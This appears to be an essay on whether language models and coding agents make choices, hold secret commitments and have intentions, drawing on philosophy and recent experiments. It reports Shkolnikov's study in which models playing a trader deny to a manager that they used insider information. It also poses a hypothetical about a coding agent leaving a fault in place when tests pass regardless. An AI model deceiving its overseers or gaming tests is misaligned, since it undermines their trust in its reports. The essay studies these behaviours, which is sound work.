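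A system that samples ten versions of a program and keeps one that passes the tests looks similar to Dennett's model, because chance supplies the variety and a reliable rule makes the selection. But it differs in three ways. First, chance affects the considerations in Dennett's model, whereas the sampling system produces ten complete answers and tests them without examining the reasoning behind them. Second, the selection in Dennett's model expresses the agent's own reasons, while a test program applies a standard that an engineer wrote. Third, the decoder draws tokens at random until the end of each answer, so a model can list excellent reasons for waiting and then draw the token "release".

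An engineer could build something closer to Dennett's model. The system would sample a list of considerations at a temperature of 1, then use greedy decoding to weigh them and reach a verdict, so chance would enter only at the first stage. A pseudorandom generator would provide enough variety, although a libertarian would want real chance. It would still be unclear whether the system weighs considerations as reasons, which Keshet disputes.

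### The luck objection

Critics of libertarianism object that chance adds luck to a decision without adding control. Suppose the programmer has a 50% chance of remembering that nobody will be on call. If she remembers, she waits, and if she doesn't, she releases the software and it fails on Saturday. She reasons equally well from what comes to mind in both cases, so the difference is luck. A checklist would give her more control, because without one, if she needs to think of three things and each has an independent 80% chance of occurring to her, she will think of all three only 51% of the time.

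Peter van Inwagen illustrated the objection by imagining that God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before Alice decides whether to lie. If her decision is undetermined, she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. After hundreds of replays, what happens in the next one seems to be a matter of chance. Van Inwagen still believes in undetermined free will.

Nobody can replay Alice's decision, but a researcher can easily replay a language model's output. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured which answer two openly available models scored higher before the decoder drew one. In one example, a model received an equipment log with seven warnings and was asked whether the log recorded more than five. The decoder's settings usually excluded the false answer. When they did not, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even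 though the model had scored the true answer higher. It would be odd to say that the model chose to answer falsely in those cases.

Dennett's model reduces the problem by placing chance early, where later reasoning can correct for it. If a silly idea occurs to the programmer, she can reject it. Robert Kane would add that someone torn between two options has reasons for both, so she will have acted for reasons whichever she takes. That is true, but it doesn't explain why she took one option rather than the other. Chance therefore need not destroy control, but the control in a two-stage decision comes from the selection, which a deterministic process can carry out.

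### Twenty questions

The ability to replay a model also bears on whether it has committed itself to anything. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and keep it secret, then tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

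Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not think of an object at the start. It produces each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares this with physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version". In Wheeler's story, the other players had secretly agreed not to pick a word, and required only that at least one word fit each new answer and all the earlier ones.

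If the chatbot names a different object when its answer is regenerated, that suggests it had not stored one. But naming an elephant every time doesn't show that it had, because it may just have a strong tendency to say "elephant" when asked.

Shkolnikov gives a more direct argument. Suppose a model is told to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Its state at that point depends on the text so far, which is the same in every run, so the state is also the same apart from small rounding differences. Two runs therefore cannot contain different secret choices, whereas two people who have both said "done" might have different numbers in mind. If one run later gives 3 and another gives 8, the difference arose when the decoder drew the final answer.

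An ordinary program could play the game properly by drawing a pseudorandom number at the start and storing it. The program would be both deterministic and committed to its number in the sense the game requires. The chatbot lacks a record of its choice, which Shanahan and colleagues note is easy to fix. The software could let the model write down an object where the user can't see it, or write it in encoded form in the visible conversation.

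### Tests of hidden choices

Several researchers have since tested how well language models keep such secrets. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on in separate games, 200 for each number. If a player has already picked a number, the probability of answering yes to "Is it 7?" is the probability of having picked 7. Each game has exactly one right number, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1.

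Seven of the models had a total of 0 because they never said yes to any number. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, reached 0.64. One version of GPT-4o came close to the correct total of 1, with 1.085, but this seems to have been a coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when it had to choose among three numbers and 0.08 when it had to choose among twenty. A total of 1 is necessary for a stored choice but does not prove that there is one.

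Huang and colleagues also had two models play a version of twenty questions with 60 possible objects and up to 250 questions about size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% of its games without a contradiction. Most of its failures therefore can't be due only to the lack of a stored object.

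Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that some of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose the secret word is "cat" or "car", and the other player has found the first two letters and guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". A system whose reply depends only on the public conversation has the same information in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes in both. It therefore cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly whichever word it chose.

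This proof assumes that the secret could have been either word after the same conversation. It doesn't apply to a program that always uses "cat", or to one that calculates its word from the first message by a fixed rule and repeats the calculation at every turn. Both programs can keep a consistent secret without private memory. But the same first message always leads to the same word, so neither program can make a new choice in each game.

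To test whether systems kept a secret, Baldelli and colleagues split a word game into several copies. They asked for the secret word in one copy and asked about particular words that fitted the clues in the others. They also tested a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and an inconsistent answer could mislead a student. Standard chat models failed regardless of size. Reasoning models can write down a secret while reasoning, but ordinary chat software discards that text before the next turn. Giving the models a private working memory made their answers consistent.

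Shkolnikov's results fit this explanation. When he only asked his two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly, their answers were spread across all ten options. When the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned that number a probability of about 99.9%. When he let the decoder draw a choice and left it in the text, the models kept to it in about 99% of cases. So a random draw can start a commitment, but the system is committed only once it has recorded the result.

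### Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman on a coding agent

Keeping a number secret is a commitment with very little content. Philosophers usually discuss intentions with more content, and coding agents provide better examples of these. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Chai and Railton (2025) name Claude Code and Cursor Agent as examples in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026.

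Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to repair a booking program that rejects 29 February. The agent writes a short plan in a file, changes the program to treat every fourth year as a leap year, and runs the tests. One test fails because the program now accepts 29 February 1900, which did not exist. The agent adds the rule about centuries, runs the tests again, and they all pass. Did it intend to correct the program?

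Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that, on her view, the answer gives the agent's reasons for acting. The coding agent's work fits this pattern well. It edited the line to add the rule about centuries, added the rule to make the program reject the false date, and did that to repair the booking program.

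However, Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. If the engineer asks the agent why it made an edit, the model generates an answer from text that already includes the edit. Shkolnikov found that his models' explanations matched whichever choice the decoder had sampled, so the model may have produced a sensible explanation only after the edit. A reason the agent wrote down beforehand is better evidence of why it made the edit, although the agent then has to read the file to find its own reason.

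Donald Davidson defended a version of the causal theory of action, which Steward rejects. He held that a reason consists of a favourable attitude toward some result and a belief that the action will help to bring it about, and that someone acts *for* that reason only if it also causes the action. To look for such a cause, the engineer can restore the coding agent's state from just before it added the rule about centuries, delete the report of the failed test, and run the agent again with the same seed. If the agent no longer adds the rule, the report affected what it did.

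A plausible reason may fail this kind of test. In another experiment, Shkolnikov had the models play an automated trader that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether it had received non-public information. The manager's ignorance of the truth raised Gemma's preference for a denial by 33 percentage points and Qwen's by 13, though the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question.

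An instruction to maximise profits also made denial more likely. If profit was the reason, the instruction should have made denial less likely when denial would cost the trader its gains. But with positively worded questions, it still increased denial by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen, compared with 12 and 9 when denial protected the gains. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. Still, the profit motive would make sense of the denial without fully explaining it, which is the distinction Davidson wanted to draw.

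Michael Bratman emphasised the role of intentions in planning. When a person intends to do something, she does not constantly reconsider it. She works out how to do it, rules out options that conflict with it, and gives up the plan only if she finds a good reason. The coding agent shows this pattern when it still aims to repair the booking program but changes its method after a test fails.

The tests of secret numbers suggest that this stability depends on the text. If the engineer deleted the plan and the original request halfway through, the model would probably have nothing to keep it on task. People also rely on written lists, so the coding agent may still have a plan. But the plan belongs to the whole system, including the files and the software that feeds them back to the model, not to the neural network alone. Keshet would presumably answer that the system still hasn't committed itself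 to anything, because the plan means nothing to it. That objection is about who has the commitment, whereas Bratman's account describes what commitment does.

### A formal test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action once an alternative guaranteed the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them.

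In another example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, losing the garage is worth -4, and he doesn't care about the car (the numbers are invented). Burning the garage is then worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. If doing nothing also brought him the insurance money, it would be worth 10, which is more than burning the garage, so he intended to get the money. If doing nothing also destroyed the car, it would still be worth 0, which is less than burning the garage, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

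More formally, let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and U the agent's utility. A set of outcomes Y is intended only if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would have been under π].

Y must also be the smallest set that makes this true. This condition handles actions done for several reasons. Alice may give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but would not give for any one of these reasons alone. She intends all three outcomes, but not the newsletter she receives as a result, because removing it from the set makes no difference. Under the full definition, an agent can also intend an outcome in some circumstances but not others. If a spy's signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to sail into the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

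The definition applies equally to deterministic and stochastic policies. Ward and colleagues treat every policy as a deterministic function and represent a stochastic one by giving the agent a private random seed as an extra input.

Researchers usually can't observe a system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If the system always acts optimally, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so, the two definitions agree. They applied the test to GPT-4 in several short conversations:

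- A user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin.
- GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, but did not stop when the user said "apple".
- When GPT-4 also had the information that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

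On this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help, to say "banana", and to say "monkey" as a means to that end. But these are demonstrations rather than a large experiment, and adding a sentence to a prompt can change more than one outcome. Ward and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest that the added sentence may instead have made the dangerous content easier to recognise, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

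The behavioural test is also very permissive, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat switches off the heating if the room is certain to be warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. The test is more useful for finding out *what* a system intends once we have some other reason to think it has intentions. Suppose the engineer tells the coding agent that the tests will count as passed whatever it submits. If the agent then leaves the fault in place, passing the tests was probably its aim. If it repairs the fault anyway, passing the tests was not its only reason for working on the program.

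### Degrees and kinds of agency

Frank Martela argued in a 2025 paper in *AI and Ethics* that some systems built on language models have "functional free will". He builds on Dennett's intentional stance and List's three conditions, and asks whether we have to assume goals, alternatives and control by intentions to understand what a system does. His two examples are an imaginary assassin drone and Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft by proposing tasks for itself, writing code to carry them out, and storing the code that works. Martela thinks the best explanation of both has to mention goals and options. He does not claim that either is conscious or that its intentions alter the course of physical events.

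His conclusion is compatible with determinism, but it has the same weakness as the accounts it builds on, because what we need in order to explain a system may depend on how much we know about it. Voyager's independence is also limited. It chooses its own tasks, but its designers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

Chai and Railton similarly observe that the final goals of AI agents in general still come mostly from people. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than a single test of agency: representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, selecting an action, planning and monitoring itself, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this without outside control. None of these requires an undetermined choice. A sponge larva that swims toward the light has these capacities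 to a low degree overall, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner. The imaginary coding agent has them to a higher degree because it planned its repair and revised it when a test failed, though an engineer gave it the task.

Chai and Railton say that chatbots have no unified self, but do not think this rules out agency. A corporation has no unified mind either, yet it can pursue goals, make agreements and break rules. Philosophers' dispute about corporations resembles the one about Keshet's thermometer. According to Fourie, Manuel Velasquez argued that only individual people have intrinsic intentionality, and that people merely treat corporations as if they had intentions.

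Fourie proposes distinguishing kinds of agency as well as degrees. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult who answers for her own conduct has individual, moral, human agency, which nobody disputes. A corporation that signs contracts has collective, legal, non-human agency, which is also well established. He considers individual non-human agency controversial, whether moral or legal, and thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the moral standard.

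Fourie defines legal agency as the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. It does not depend on inner motives in the way that moral agency does. The law could therefore give an AI system some legal standing without settling whether it has intentions. Doing so would not show that the system understood its task or cared whether its answers were right.
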